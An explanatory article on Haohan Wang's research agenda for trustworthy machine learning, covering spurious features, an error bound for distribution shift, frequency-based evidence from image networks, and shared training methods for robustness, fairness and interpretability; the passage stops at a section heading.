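# Haohan Wang's research agenda for trustworthy machine learning

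## What Wang means by trustworthy machine learning

Trustworthy machine learning is the study of what makes a model dependable in practical use. A model can score well on its tests and still fail on new data, be vulnerable to attack, work worse for some groups of people than for others, or produce predictions that nobody can explain. Researchers have mostly worked on these problems separately. Haohan Wang, an assistant professor of information sciences at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thinks they share a cause in the data: models learn to rely on features that predict the right answer in the training set but that users never wanted them to use. Wang finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2021, working with Eric Xing, and joined Illinois in August 2022.

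*Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023), a survey of methods from across the field, contains the longest statement of this view. Haoyang Liu and Maheep Chaudhary contributed equally to it, so the definitions below are theirs as well as Wang's.

### Standard training and spurious features

The survey starts from the ordinary way of training a model, which goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. A developer collects *n* examples, each consisting of an input *x* (say, a photograph) and its correct label *y*. The developer also chooses a loss function ℓ, which gives a higher number the worse a prediction matches the label. Training then looks for the parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the model *f*, that make the average loss as small as possible:

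$$\underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \ell(f(x;\theta),\,y)$$

The formula has no term for which parts of the input the model should use, so the model can rely on any pattern that lowers the average.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with photographs of sea turtles and tortoises, labelled by human annotators. Most of the sea turtle pictures have blue water in the background, while the tortoises appear in many settings. A marine biologist would tell the two apart by the feet or the shell. A model trained by ERM will probably use the water, because the background colour correlates so closely with the label. The water is a spurious feature, meaning one that is associated with the label in the training data but that the model should not use.

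Suppose every sea turtle in the training data swims in blue water and no tortoise does. A model that checks only for blue then makes no mistakes on that data, and neither does a model that checks only the feet. ERM scores the two equally, so it gives no basis for choosing the one that checks the feet. But only that model would recognize a sea turtle photographed on a beach.

Ordinary testing does little to expose the shortcut. Developers commonly test a model on pictures from the same collection as the training set, where the turtles are still in the water, so a model that relies on the water still scores well. Liu and colleagues think this is why benchmark scores overstate how well models will do in the world, though they acknowledge other explanations. Earlier researchers reported similar cases. They described classifiers that use snow in the background to tell huskies from wolves, and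 found that in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the presence of a fisher correlates with the labels for fish.

In statistics, a confounder is a variable that creates a non-causal association between two others. In their survey, Liu and colleagues use the word more loosely, for almost any non-causal feature that is statistically related to the label. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences profile *Haohan Wang* defines spurious signals as features that are statistically associated with the target but not causal. Liu and colleagues also use "causal" loosely, and they put both "causal" and "spurious" in quotation marks because which features people prefer depends on the setting. The preferred features need not be causal, especially in fairness research. If past managers hired on the basis of gender, for example, then gender was a cause of the decisions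 in the data, but an employer still has good reason to keep a model from using it.

Another question is whether the animal in a picture causes the label or the label causes the picture. Liu and colleagues answer that the pixels cause human annotators to label an image in a certain way. This lets them apply causal analysis to a fixed dataset, and it makes human perception the standard for what a model should learn. But if a hurried annotator relied on the blue water to label an image, the water would be a cause of the label. The account therefore works best where annotators look at what an expert would look at.

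### The definition and its four topics

Liu and colleagues define trustworthy machine learning as the development, deployment and use of models that are "reliable, ethical, and transparent". They treat it as an umbrella term for fairness, security, privacy, explainability and robustness. This definition could cover almost anything one might want from a model, but their survey is much narrower in practice, with four topics.

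*Robustness to distribution shift* means that a model keeps its accuracy on other datasets that human users consider similar to the training data. A model trained on photographs of turtles should recognize sketches of turtles without any background, as a person would. How hard this is depends on what the developer knows beforehand. In domain adaptation, the developer has unlabeled examples from the new setting. In domain generalization, the developer has data from several settings and must prepare for an unseen one. Other researchers start with a particular spurious feature, such as image texture, and try to stop the model from learning it.

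*Adversarial robustness*, which the survey also calls security, concerns deliberate changes to a model's input. For example, an attacker adds carefully chosen noise to a picture of a panda, and the model labels it a gibbon even though people still see a panda. Researchers limit how much the attacker can change the input, usually by writing *d*(*x′*, *x*) ≤ ε, which means that the distance between the altered input *x′* and the original *x* may not exceed a small number ε. Without a limit, the exercise would be pointless because the attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon.

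Liu and colleagues treat these two topics as one. They consider a model robust if it keeps performing under changes that stakeholders think should not matter, whether the change is obvious, such as from photograph to sketch, or too small to see.

*Fairness* problems come in two kinds. Outcome discrimination means that a model uses an attribute it should not use, for example by learning a link between ethnicity and salary. Quality disparity means that a model works badly for people who are underrepresented in its training data, as when a face recognition system trained on Caucasian faces does poorly on Asian ones. Outcome discrimination fits the turtle story closely, with ethnicity in place of the water. Quality disparity fits it less well; the authors place it closer to distribution shift, and the remedies they describe often just give the underrepresented examples more weight.

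In this survey, *interpretability* means reporting which features a model used to reach a prediction. For the turtle classifier, a good explanation would show whether the prediction depended on the shell or the sea. Liu and colleagues leave out the other large branch of interpretability research, which studies how a network's internal parts together produce an answer.

They also leave privacy out of their survey, though it is part of their definition. They set aside resilience to wrong labels, and they take the criterion of fairness as given instead of asking what it should be. They chose the four topics partly for their "internal connections", so it is less surprising that the topics turn out to be connected. The survey gives no reason to think that a leak of private training data, for example, comes from a model using the wrong features.

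Other researchers define the field differently. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a similarly ambitious survey by Han, Yao and colleagues (2025), covers noisy data, differential privacy (a mathematical method of limiting what a model reveals about any one person), and problems of large models such as jailbreak prompts and hallucination. It also covers distribution shift and adversarial examples, as Liu and colleagues do, but has no chapter on fairness or interpretability.

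### Why stakeholders come into the definition

In the survey, each topic depends on somebody's judgment. Robustness concerns datasets that *users* consider similar, and an adversarial change is one that *people* cannot see. Liu and colleagues generalize from this in their introduction, claiming that nobody can study trustworthy machine learning without prior knowledge. They mean knowledge of what stakeholders want, which has to come from somewhere other than the labelled examples.

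For robustness, they imagine a model that learns to separate triangles from circles. Two different boundaries fit the training data, and which one is useful depends on where the model will work. So a study of robustness has to specify what the model should be robust against. In the turtle example, a biologist would want the model to ignore the blue water, while somebody sorting the same photographs by habitat would want it to use the water and ignore the shell. Security research likewise has to specify the kind of attack and sometimes its strength, which is the ε in the formula above.

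Fairness is a more familiar example. Software that predicts whom to hire should not use ethnicity or gender, but a table of past hires doesn't mark those columns as off limits, so somebody has to name them. Many of the methods in the survey therefore need the sensitive attribute as a labelled input.

The choice of standard is easier to miss in interpretability. Some researchers think an explanation is better the fewer features it picks out, while others prefer features that are related to each other. For a photograph, the first group would favour a handful of separate pixels and the second a connected patch, such as the whole shell. The two standards can rank the same explanation methods differently and lead researchers to build different ones.

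Developers can use this knowledge in training in two main ways. They can add a term to the training objective that penalizes the unwanted feature (regularization), or they can train on altered copies of the data in which that feature varies (data augmentation). Much of the survey condenses such methods into a few "master equations". Liu and colleagues argue that even methods that seem to need no prior knowledge usually rest on an unstated assumption. For example, they describe methods that treat whatever a model learns early in training as spurious. Researchers had found that spurious features are easier to learn in certain datasets. Such a method would presumably suppress the feature people want if that feature were the easier one to learn.

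The claim is partly true by definition. If robustness means withstanding the changes that users consider harmless, one has to ask users which changes those are. Liu and colleagues more or less concede this when they write that communities who disagree most likely define the term differently. But the claim also has a more substantial part, which the extreme version of the turtle example shows. When two rules fit every training example equally well, more examples of the same kind will not distinguish them. The information has to come from elsewhere, such as a person's instructions, a different dataset or an assumption in the method. The claim leaves open whose instructions count. A job applicant and an employer, for example, are both stakeholders in a hiring model but may want different things from it.

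### From confounders to AI agents

The agenda began in medicine, with confounders in the ordinary sense, such as age and gender. *Removing Confounding Factors Associated Weights in Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and Xing, 2018) aims to make networks that predict disease work on patient groups other than those they were trained on. If the sick patients in one hospital's data are mostly older than the healthy ones, a network can do well by recognizing age, but it will then do badly in a hospital where the ages differ. The method removes the influence of such factors with minimal changes to a network's architecture, so developers can add it to most existing networks. The team tested it on CT scans, MRA images (which show blood vessels) and EEG recordings of brain waves, and reported better accuracy across patient groups.

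Wang was also working on genetic data in the same period. A 2019 paper with Benjamin Lengerich, Bryon Aragam and Xing dealt with selecting relevant variables in genomic data when many are correlated. That year the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre, named Wang one of its rising stars in biomedicine for the work on confounding factors in deep learning.

Wang's doctoral thesis, *Toward Robust Machine Learning by Countering Superficial Features* (2021), widened the subject. It aimed to extend the success of machine learning beyond the i.i.d. setting, the textbook assumption that the training data and all later data are independent draws from the same distribution. The change of term from "confounding factors" to "superficial features" suits the wider subject, because a researcher can name and correct for a patient's age, which a hospital records, but nobody records the texture of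 a photograph. The term kept changing after the thesis, though the idea changed less. In 2022 Wang, Zeyi Huang, Hanlin Zhang, Yong Jae Lee and Xing wrote of "misaligned features" in a paper that also gave the idea a mathematical form, with a bound on a model's error. By the 2023 survey the usual term was "spurious features".

Wang remained interested in medicine throughout. In *Wang to join iSchool faculty*, a 2022 announcement from the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, Wang spoke of improving the trustworthiness of data science methods "to push the frontier of understanding biomedical problems".

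In August 2023, Haohan Wang helped give a tutorial at KDD, a large data mining conference. The slides, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Jindong Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), are easy to misattribute because two of the five authors are named Wang. Haohan Wang presented two forty-minute parts, on out-of-distribution generalization (performance under distribution shift) and on interpretability. Jindong Wang, then at Microsoft Research, presented the overview and the parts on robust machine learning and large models. The overview's definition is therefore Jindong Wang's, and it differs from the survey's. It lists robustness, generalization, interpretability, fairness and privacy, and uses "robustness" only for resistance to malicious attack, whereas Liu and colleagues would also include generalization.

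Wang has taught the subject at Illinois every spring from 2024 to 2026. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences lists the course as "Trustworthy Machine Learning" among the special topics in *IS 597 Advanced Topics in Data Analytics & Data Science*. What appears to be its syllabus follows the survey closely, down to separate weeks for outcome discrimination and quality disparity. It begins with three weeks on linear regression and its variants, and includes a week on privacy, which the survey leaves out.

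The lab has changed how it describes itself. In spring 2024 it listed trustworthy machine learning first among its interests and computational biology second. Within trustworthy machine learning, it emphasized the statistics that robustness, causality and interpretability share. The lab also built software, partly because it holds that trustworthiness involves users by definition. One program, Robustar, applies the stakeholder claim by helping users point out spurious features.

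By late 2026 the order had changed. AI agents for science came first, meaning systems of several language models that carry out complex analyses of genetic data. Computational biology again came second. "Trustworthy & Secure AI" came third, combining robustness to spurious signals with defences against the misuse of language models. Security now covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, whereas in the survey it mostly concerned small changes to an input. Fairness and interpretability are no longer headline topics.

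The change is mainly one of emphasis. The lab now presents itself as building AI systems that do science, and trustworthiness has become one of its three lines of work instead of the overall heading. The list of research areas may overstate the change, since it also serves to attract students and collaborators. Wang was still teaching the course in 2026 and still offering talks on spurious features. The biology is not new, since the university was already describing the work in 2022 as trustworthy machine learning for biomedical problems.

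## Why spurious features are treated as the common cause

Wang's argument for a common cause starts with the question of when a model trained on one dataset should work on another. People expect a model trained on handwritten digits to read house numbers in street photographs, because a 2 is a 2 in both, but they don't expect it to sort pictures of clothing. In slides for the 2023 KDD tutorial, Wang calls pairs like the digits and house numbers "similar but different", and the rest of the theory depends on exactly what that phrase means.

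### Two rules that fit the same data

A labelling function is a rule that assigns a label to every input. Wang calls two datasets similar if a single labelling function gives the right answers on both. He calls them different if a second labelling function also fits the training data, but only by coincidence, and gives wrong answers elsewhere. In the turtle photographs, one rule is based on the feet and the other on the water.

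ERM does not favor the shared rule, so a model may learn the other one and fail on the new data. Wang, Huang and colleagues build their theory on this problem in *Toward Learning Human-aligned Cross-domain Robust Models by Countering Misaligned Features* (2022).

When a well-known adaptation method failed to transfer from handwritten digits to house numbers, some researchers proposed that the correct labelling function had changed between the two datasets. Wang objects that people label both a handwritten 2 and a house-number 2 as "2" for a reason, so they must have a shared rule in mind. A model could not learn a changed rule from the first dataset alone, but if the rule is shared, the model failed because it learned a different one based on spurious features.

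### The curse of universal approximation

Wang and colleagues turn this picture into a limit on how badly a model can do on the new data. They write *f*ₕ for the labelling function people want (*h* for human) and *f*ₘ for the spurious one (*m* for misaligned). With θ now standing for the whole trained model, they state that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\epsilon_{P_t}(\theta) \le \hat{\epsilon}_{P_s}(\theta) + c(\theta) + \phi(|\Theta|, n, \delta)$$

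The left-hand side is the model's error rate on the new data. The first term on the right is its error rate on the *n* training examples. The last term, φ, is a standard allowance for luck, which grows with the number of models |Θ| that training could have chosen from and shrinks as *n* grows. The new term is *c*(θ), the share of training examples that the model gets right by relying on spurious features:

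$$c(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \mathbb{I}[\theta(x)=y]\; r(\theta, \mathcal{A}(f_m, x))$$

Here 𝒜(*f*ₘ, *x*) is the smallest set of features that the spurious rule needs to label *x*, such as the patch of water. The factor 𝕀 is 1 if the model labels *x* correctly and 0 otherwise. The factor *r* is 1 if some change to those features alone makes the model's answer wrong. To compute *c*, one takes each photograph the model labels correctly, tries other backgrounds, and counts the photograph if any of them makes the answer wrong.

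An invented example with 1,000 training photographs shows the effect of the extra term, *c*. Model A gets 20 wrong, and 300 of its correct answers flip when the background changes, so its training error is 0.02 and its *c* is 0.30. Model B gets 50 wrong, but only 40 of its correct answers flip, so its training error is 0.05 and its *c* is 0.04. Before the complexity term φ is added, the bound is 0.32 for A and 0.09 for B. Someone who looked only at training error would choose A, but B has the better guarantee. A could still do better on a particular new dataset, such as one where all the sea turtles are in the sea again.

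How much φ adds depends on the model. In the simplest version of the theorem, φ is the square root of (log |Θ| + log(1/δ)) / 2*n*. With a million candidate models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, φ is about 0.03. For a network with 11 million adjustable 32-bit numbers and 50,000 training images, it is nearly 50. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this version guarantees nothing about that network's error rate. It is more useful for comparing models of the same kind, which have the same φ, and for showing developers what to reduce besides training error.

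Wang and colleagues call the theorem the curse of universal approximation. Large neural networks can approximate practically any function. That is usually an advantage, but it also means they can learn *f*ₘ even when nobody has noticed it.

The theorem assumes that there are only two labels, that each answer counts as either right or wrong, and that *f*ₕ is correct for every possible input. It also assumes only one spurious rule, though the team suspects that real data usually contain more. The strongest assumption is that whenever a model labels an example correctly, it has learned at least one of the two rules for that example. This excludes a model that answers "sea turtle" only when it finds both flippers and blue water, because such a model follows neither rule.

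Earlier bounds for domain adaptation have a similar form, with two terms in place of *c*. *D* measures how far apart the two distributions are, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single model could reach on both. Calculating λ requires labels from the new setting, which developers in domain adaptation do not have, and Wang's tutorial slides mark it as "not estimable". In their 2022 bound, Wang and colleagues assume that *f*ₕ is right everywhere and that the model class is large enough, so some model makes no errors on either dataset and λ is zero.

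In exchange, they get a bound that requires no data from the new setting but does require knowledge of the spurious rule, which they accept as unavoidable. They also show that *c* is no larger than *D* if the training data cover every kind of example in the new data and the spurious rule is never right on the new data, even by chance. In the paper's appendix experiments, *c* was often closer to the test error than *D* was.

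The proof estimates error on the new data by adding the training examples that the model gets wrong to those it gets right only through the spurious rule. This step is weak because the standard argument for it only covers new data from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose a model has to tell mammals from fish, and dolphins make up 1% of its training photographs. It gets every dolphin wrong and everything else right for the right reasons, so its training error is 1% and *c* is zero. If half of the new photographs show dolphins, its error is 50%.

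The theorem therefore needs the further assumption that the examples a model gets wrong do not become more common. This matters for the claim of a common cause because an increase in those examples can produce quality disparity without any spurious feature. Quality disparity means that a model works badly for people who are rare in its training data.

### How data collection ties the features together

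The bound takes the spurious rule as given. Liu and colleagues explain where the rule comes from with a causal graph of four variables, which are the desired features, the spurious features, the input and the label. Arrows run from both kinds of feature to the input, since the animal and the background both shape the photograph. Only the desired features have an arrow to the label. A dashed line joins the two kinds of feature to show that something outside the graph makes them occur together. In the turtle case, the outside cause is data collection, because photographers mostly find sea turtles in the sea.

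A model can therefore infer the animal from the background, and the label from the animal, even though the background has no influence on the label. In photographs of the same animals in transport boxes, the background would no longer indicate the animal, but the animal would still indicate the label.

Liu and colleagues use the same graph for their other topics and change only what the spurious variable represents. In fairness research, the variable is often demographic information, and in domain generalization it is whatever identifies the source of the data. They acknowledge that the variable is harder to model in adversarial attacks, where it can vary continuously in many dimensions.

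The survey's main graph omits the arrow from spurious features to the label on the assumption that the labels are correct. Liu and colleagues also draw a graph with that arrow, and point out that inputs and labels alone are not enough to distinguish the two graphs. The difference matters little for training, since a model can exploit the association either way, but it matters a lot for repairing the data. Photographing both animals in the same places would remove the association between water and label. But if past managers hired on the basis of gender, the labels would still be biased even if an employer collected equal numbers of records from men and women, so the main graph is wrong for those records.

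### Evidence from high-frequency image components

*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019), presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020, provides some early evidence that networks learn rules people cannot see. A sum of waves can represent any image. The slow waves, or low frequencies, carry the broad shapes, while the fast waves, or high frequencies, carry fine detail that people barely notice. The team used a Fourier transform to split each image into a low-frequency version, containing the frequencies within a radius *r* of the centre of the spectrum, and a high-frequency version containing the rest.

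They trained ResNet-18, a common image network at the time, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They show eight test pictures for which the network correctly classified the original and the high-frequency version, which looks nearly empty to a person, but misclassified the low-frequency version, which looks almost the same as the original. The team selected these pictures to illustrate the effect, so the examples show that it happens but not how often.

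The team also trained networks on only one version of the pictures and tested them on ordinary ones:

| Radius *r* | Test accuracy, trained on low frequencies | Test accuracy, trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

All of these networks reached at least 93% accuracy on their own training pictures. Guessing would give 10% on the test, which used ordinary pictures. So high-frequency detail is enough to fit the training labels, but a network trained only on it classifies ordinary pictures very poorly. The test may somewhat understate how useful such detail is, since ordinary pictures also contain broad shapes that were absent from these networks' training pictures.

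A network trained on complete pictures learned the low frequencies first. After one pass through the data, it correctly labelled about 40% of the blurriest training pictures (*r* = 4). The team attributes this to people having chosen the labels by looking at broad shapes, so that learning those shapes reduces the error fastest and the network learns fine detail later, to gain the last few points of accuracy. The features people want came first in this case, contrary to the assumption behind methods that treat whatever a model learns early as spurious.

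Wang and colleagues also used fine detail to explain adversarial examples, since an attacker can change the network's prediction by altering detail that people don't notice. To test this, they smoothed the filters in a trained network's first layer, without retraining it, to make it less sensitive to high frequencies. Under a standard attack called PGD, with ε = 0.03, accuracy rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, but on unaltered pictures it fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. A network trained on attacked pictures reached 40.3% under attack and 70.7% on unaltered pictures. The smoothing was crude, but its small effect suggests that first-layer sensitivity to fine detail accounts for only part of the vulnerability.

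The team found a similar mismatch in object detection, the task of locating objects in a picture. The model's average score fell from 35.6% to 27.5% on low-frequency images. Yet in 1,684 of the 5,000 images, it recognized some objects better in the low-frequency version, for no reason the team could see. All these results come from fairly small convolutional networks from 2019, so they are evidence that such rules exist and that networks can learn them, but little evidence of how much today's models rely on them.

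### Failures without a spurious feature

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Contamination* that some factor other than spurious correlation must be more important in many failures under distribution shift. They used pretrained models such as CLIP, an image and text model from OpenAI that handles new kinds of pictures unusually well. CLIP's encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and they trained a new network of the same design to produce the same numbers for each training picture. If the difficulty lay in finding good features, this should have solved it, because the new network was given those features to copy.

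The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary models and the originals. On two other benchmarks they did even worse. Zhang and colleagues reason that any spurious correlations in the original's features should have hurt the original and the copy alike. However, the experiment does not rule out spurious features, because Wang's argument about two rules also applies to copying. If shells and blue water coincide in the training pictures, the copy can use the water to reproduce the number that stands for "shell".

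Their mathematical result is harder to answer. It concerns a small network with one hidden layer and data constructed so that the background features are unrelated to the label. An illustration would be training the network on photographs of sea turtles and tortoises all taken in daylight, then testing it on photographs taken at night.

Each hidden unit sums its weighted inputs and passes on the sum only if it is positive. During training, many units become active for only one class. An example changes a unit's weights only if it activates the unit, so a unit that is active for turtles learns whatever is in the turtle pictures, including the daylight. The tortoise pictures contain just as much daylight, but they don't activate the unit, so they don't cancel out the daylight's effect on its weights. Suppose the shell and the daylight each add 0.5 to the unit's sum. At night the light contributes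 −0.5, so the sum is zero and the unit no longer passes on the shell's contribution.

Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network's loss approaches zero on the training distribution but stays high on the shifted one. In a linear network, where every unit responds to every example, the two classes cancel out and the problem disappears. They also found signs of the problem in deeper networks. When they padded CIFAR-10 pictures with red pixels unrelated to the label, the colour appeared in the features a deep network learned. They leave a proof for more than two classes and more complicated networks to future work.

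This conflicts with two parts of Wang's account. Daylight does not predict the label, so no rule based on daylight alone could fit the training data. The trained network also combines shell and light, much like the model excluded by the 2022 theorem, which needs both flippers and water.

Wang's framework could still count "go by the shell, as long as it is light" as a spurious rule, because the theorem requires only a second function that agrees with the desired one on the training data and differs elsewhere. But on that reading, almost any model that does perfectly in training and fails later has learned a spurious rule, so the claim that spurious features are the common cause no longer explains much. This reading also abandons the usual definition, in which a spurious feature is statistically associated with the label. It seems better to accept contamination as a second cause, which can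 occur alongside spurious features.

The practical side of Wang's position holds up better. Zhang and colleagues suggest training only on the core features, but they consider it an open problem how to identify those features without being told what they are. Wang expects stakeholders to supply that kind of knowledge.

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

A different objection concerns the word "spurious" itself. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers called correlations spurious. (This Wang is the sociologist Skyler Wang.) Only 12 papers used a causal definition. In 126 papers, the objection was that the correlation would not hold on new data; in 104, that it was irrelevant to the task; in 80, that it could be harmful; and in 53, that a person would not use it. Some papers gave more than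 one reason.

One of Bell and Wang's examples is a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that learned to look at a metal token technicians place on the patient. The token's position differs between hospitals. All four complaints apply here, so it hardly matters which one a researcher has in mind, but it does matter in other cases. For example, the moon affects both the brightness of the night and the tides, so a model could predict one from the other quite reliably, even though the brightness does not cause the tides. That correlation is spurious by the statistical definition, but somebody who only wants predictions that hold up would keep it. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer or user expects.

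Haohan Wang and his coauthors already concede most of this. Liu and colleagues let the meaning of "spurious" vary with the setting, and in their 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues leave the choice of which of two functions is *f*ₕ to people rather than to a statistical property. They also don't want models to match human perception everywhere. For discoveries at the molecular level, they expect it to be useful for a model to pick up what people cannot.

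The theory does not specify *f*ₕ, so any of the four complaints can supply it. That works as long as people agree on the definition. They might disagree about a high-frequency pattern that people cannot see but that holds up in every new dataset. Someone who wants a model to see as people do would call the pattern spurious, while someone who wants accuracy would want the model to use it. The same model could have a *c* of 0.30 or zero, depending on which of them defines *f*ₘ.

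## How one set of methods serves robustness, fairness and interpretability

Once people agree on which features a model should ignore, a developer still has to train it to ignore them. Researchers in each field invented their own methods for this, and Liu and colleagues reduce most of them to three master equations. Each equation is empirical risk minimization with something added. In the theory of Wang and coauthors, the first two are ways to lower *c*, the term in the error bound that counts reliance on spurious features.

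### Three changes to standard training

The first master equation adds a penalty:

$$\underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\ell(f(x;\theta),\,y) - \lambda\,\ell(h(f_k(x;\theta);\phi),\,s)\Big]$$

Here *f*ₖ is the output of the model's first *k* layers, its internal representation of the input. A second model *h*, the side model, takes that representation as input and predicts *s*, the unwanted signal. The developer trains *h* to predict *s* as accurately as possible, and trains the main model to label the input correctly while making *h* fail. The number λ sets how much weight the main model's training gives to making *h* fail. In the turtle example, *s* could be the type of background. If even a good side model cannot distinguish sea from land using the representation, the later layers probably can't use the background either.

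The second equation trains the model on the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)}\ \max_{x':\,d(x',x)\le\epsilon} \ell(f(x';\theta),\,y)$$

For each example, the developer searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most, then trains the model on the changed input with its original label. The distance *d* and the limit ε define which changes are permitted. If replacing the background is permitted, the model is trained on images of sea turtles in front of whatever background raises the loss most.

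The third equation gives some examples more weight, through a factor α:

$$\underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \alpha(x,y,\theta)\,\ell(f(x;\theta),\,y)$$

Suppose a training set has 100 sea turtles, 90 of them in water, and 100 tortoises, 10 of them in water. Someone who sees only the water in a photograph can guess "sea turtle" and be right 90% of the time. If the developer weights each photograph by one divided by the probability of its label given its background, a sea turtle in water gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and a sea turtle on land gets 1/0.1, or 10. The two groups of sea turtles and the two groups of tortoises then count as 100 photographs each, so the background no longer predicts the label.

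Each equation requires a different kind of prior knowledge. The penalty needs a description of the unwanted signal, and the worst-case search needs a definition of a harmless change. Weighting needs either group labels or a rule for guessing which examples the model handles poorly. A common rule gives more weight to examples with a high loss, but it would also give more weight to mislabelled photographs.

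### What the side model predicts

The first equation has the most varied uses, because the side model can have many different targets:

| Field | What the side model predicts | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Whether an example comes from the old or the new setting | Unlabelled examples from the new setting |
| Domain generalization | Which training dataset an example comes from | A record of each example's source |
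| Fairness | A sensitive attribute, such as gender | That attribute for each training example |
| Spurious features | The class label, from texture or small patches alone | A side model that can see only those features |

The domain adversarial neural network, a method for domain adaptation, popularized this design. Many fairness researchers reused it almost unchanged, replacing the dataset with the sensitive attribute. Wang's tutorial slides include a related method for single-cell RNA data, where the unwanted signal is the batch in which a laboratory measured the cells.

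In the last row of the table, the side model predicts the same label that the main model is supposed to learn. Penalizing every feature that predicts the label would be self-defeating, so the developer uses prior knowledge to restrict the information available to the side model.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, used a side model to predict what a whole picture shows from one small patch at a time. Its input is the list of numbers that the early layers of the main convolutional network produce for each patch. The team first trained the main network normally, then added a penalty when the side model predicted well. The penalty pushes the main network towards patterns that appear only when it combines patches, such as the outline of a shell.

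They tested the method on CIFAR-10 pictures whose colours or textures they had altered in four ways. A standard ResNet-50 averaged 63.9% accuracy and the new method 66.3%. A domain adversarial network averaged 62.0%, even though its training included the unlabelled test pictures. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the method raised accuracy on sketches from 54.0% to 62.6% and the average over all four styles from 67.0% to 71.3%. The best competitor without extra data augmentation averaged 72.6%, but it required a style label for each training picture.

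Because such benchmarks were small, the team also built ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketch-like images that matches ImageNet's validation set in categories and size. The team's method raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an early deep network, only slightly on this set, from 12.0% to 13.1%, according to figures in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020). That paper's own method, which alters training images with random filters, raised a weaker AlexNet's accuracy from 10.3% to 18.1%.

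The penalty can also make a representation less useful by removing a difference between datasets that the task depends on. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* for models that count objects in pictures, where one dataset may be more crowded than another. They therefore match representations only between regions of similar density.

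### From adversarial training to explanations

The second equation comes from security research. The PGD attack changes a picture step by step to raise a fixed model's loss, whereas ordinary training changes the model to lower its loss on a fixed picture. In adversarial training, the developer runs such an attack at every training step and trains the model on the altered pictures. The same equation covers some methods for distribution shift and fairness, which define the permitted change differently.

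Every altered picture has a known original, so the developer can also penalize any difference between the model's outputs for the two. This serves the same purpose as the side model, but more directly. Liu and colleagues show that training on altered copies has a similar effect even without this penalty. Training pushes the outputs for both versions of a picture toward the same correct label, and if each is within 0.1 of that label, they differ by at most 0.2.

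In their 2022 paper on misaligned features, Wang, Huang and coauthors combined the first two equations. According to Wang's slides, the method alters each picture's frequencies at several radii and keeps the version hardest for the model. A side model then classifies pictures as original or altered, with the alteration providing the labels. The team tested the combination on a nine-class version of ImageNet, alongside methods that use only a penalty or only altered data. The combination needs no record of where each picture came from, but it still assumes that the altered frequencies do not matter to people.

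For interpretability, Liu and colleagues write a separate equation:

$$\max_{x'}\ e(f(x';\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x',x)\le\epsilon$$

The model stays fixed while the method searches for the change to the input that most affects some measure *e*, such as the change in the prediction. If blurring the shell in an image changes the answer and blurring the water does not, the model was using the shell. An attacker runs nearly the same search but wants a change that people cannot see, while an explanation has to use a visible one.

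Liu and colleagues admit that this equation is less elegant than the others. The limit *d*(*x′*, *x*) ≤ ε describes most attacks directly, but fitting it to each explanation method takes extra work. Many of those methods set features to zero or to an average value instead of searching for a worst case. Interpretability therefore shares a way of probing models with the other fields, but the equation doesn't include a training step that could correct a model that relies on the water.

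### The methods in Pearl's causal hierarchy

Liu and colleagues also sort the methods by the three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy. Association concerns what one observation indicates about another, such as what water in a photograph indicates about the label. ERM learns associations. Intervention concerns the average effect of changing something, such as how a model's predictions shift if a researcher turns every photograph grey. A counterfactual concerns how a single past case would have turned out under different conditions, such as whether a rejected loan applicant would have been approved with a full-time job.

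Reweighting belongs to the level of intervention. Weights like the 1.1 and 10 above, which statisticians call inverse probability weights, imitate a dataset with randomly assigned backgrounds. Liu and colleagues place the side-model penalty at the same level, as an intervention on the representation.

Generated variants of an input belong to the level of counterfactuals, since each one shows what a particular photograph would have looked like with the same animal somewhere else. To produce one, the generator infers whatever is specific to that photograph, such as the individual animal and the light, then changes the background and redraws the picture with everything else held fixed. The survey also discusses such variants under intervention, because a dataset of them with random backgrounds works like a randomized trial.

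The mapping makes the assumptions behind each method easier to see. According to a theorem about the hierarchy, data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher level. Labelled photographs are associational data, but an instruction to ignore the background raises a higher-level question about what should happen when the background changes. This strengthens the survey's claim that developers need prior knowledge.

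The mapping helps less with actual calculations, which require measured variables. Nobody records a turtle's biological features separately from its picture. Some researchers get around this by redefining the desired features as information decoded from the image, which reverses an arrow in the survey's causal graph. Features can also be entangled. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, give the example of a bear's fur, whose colour depends on where the bear lives. If a generator moves a bear from snow to forest, it is unclear whether the fur should change too, and training the generator on the same biased photographs provides little basis for an answer.

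### Whether the methods beat standard training

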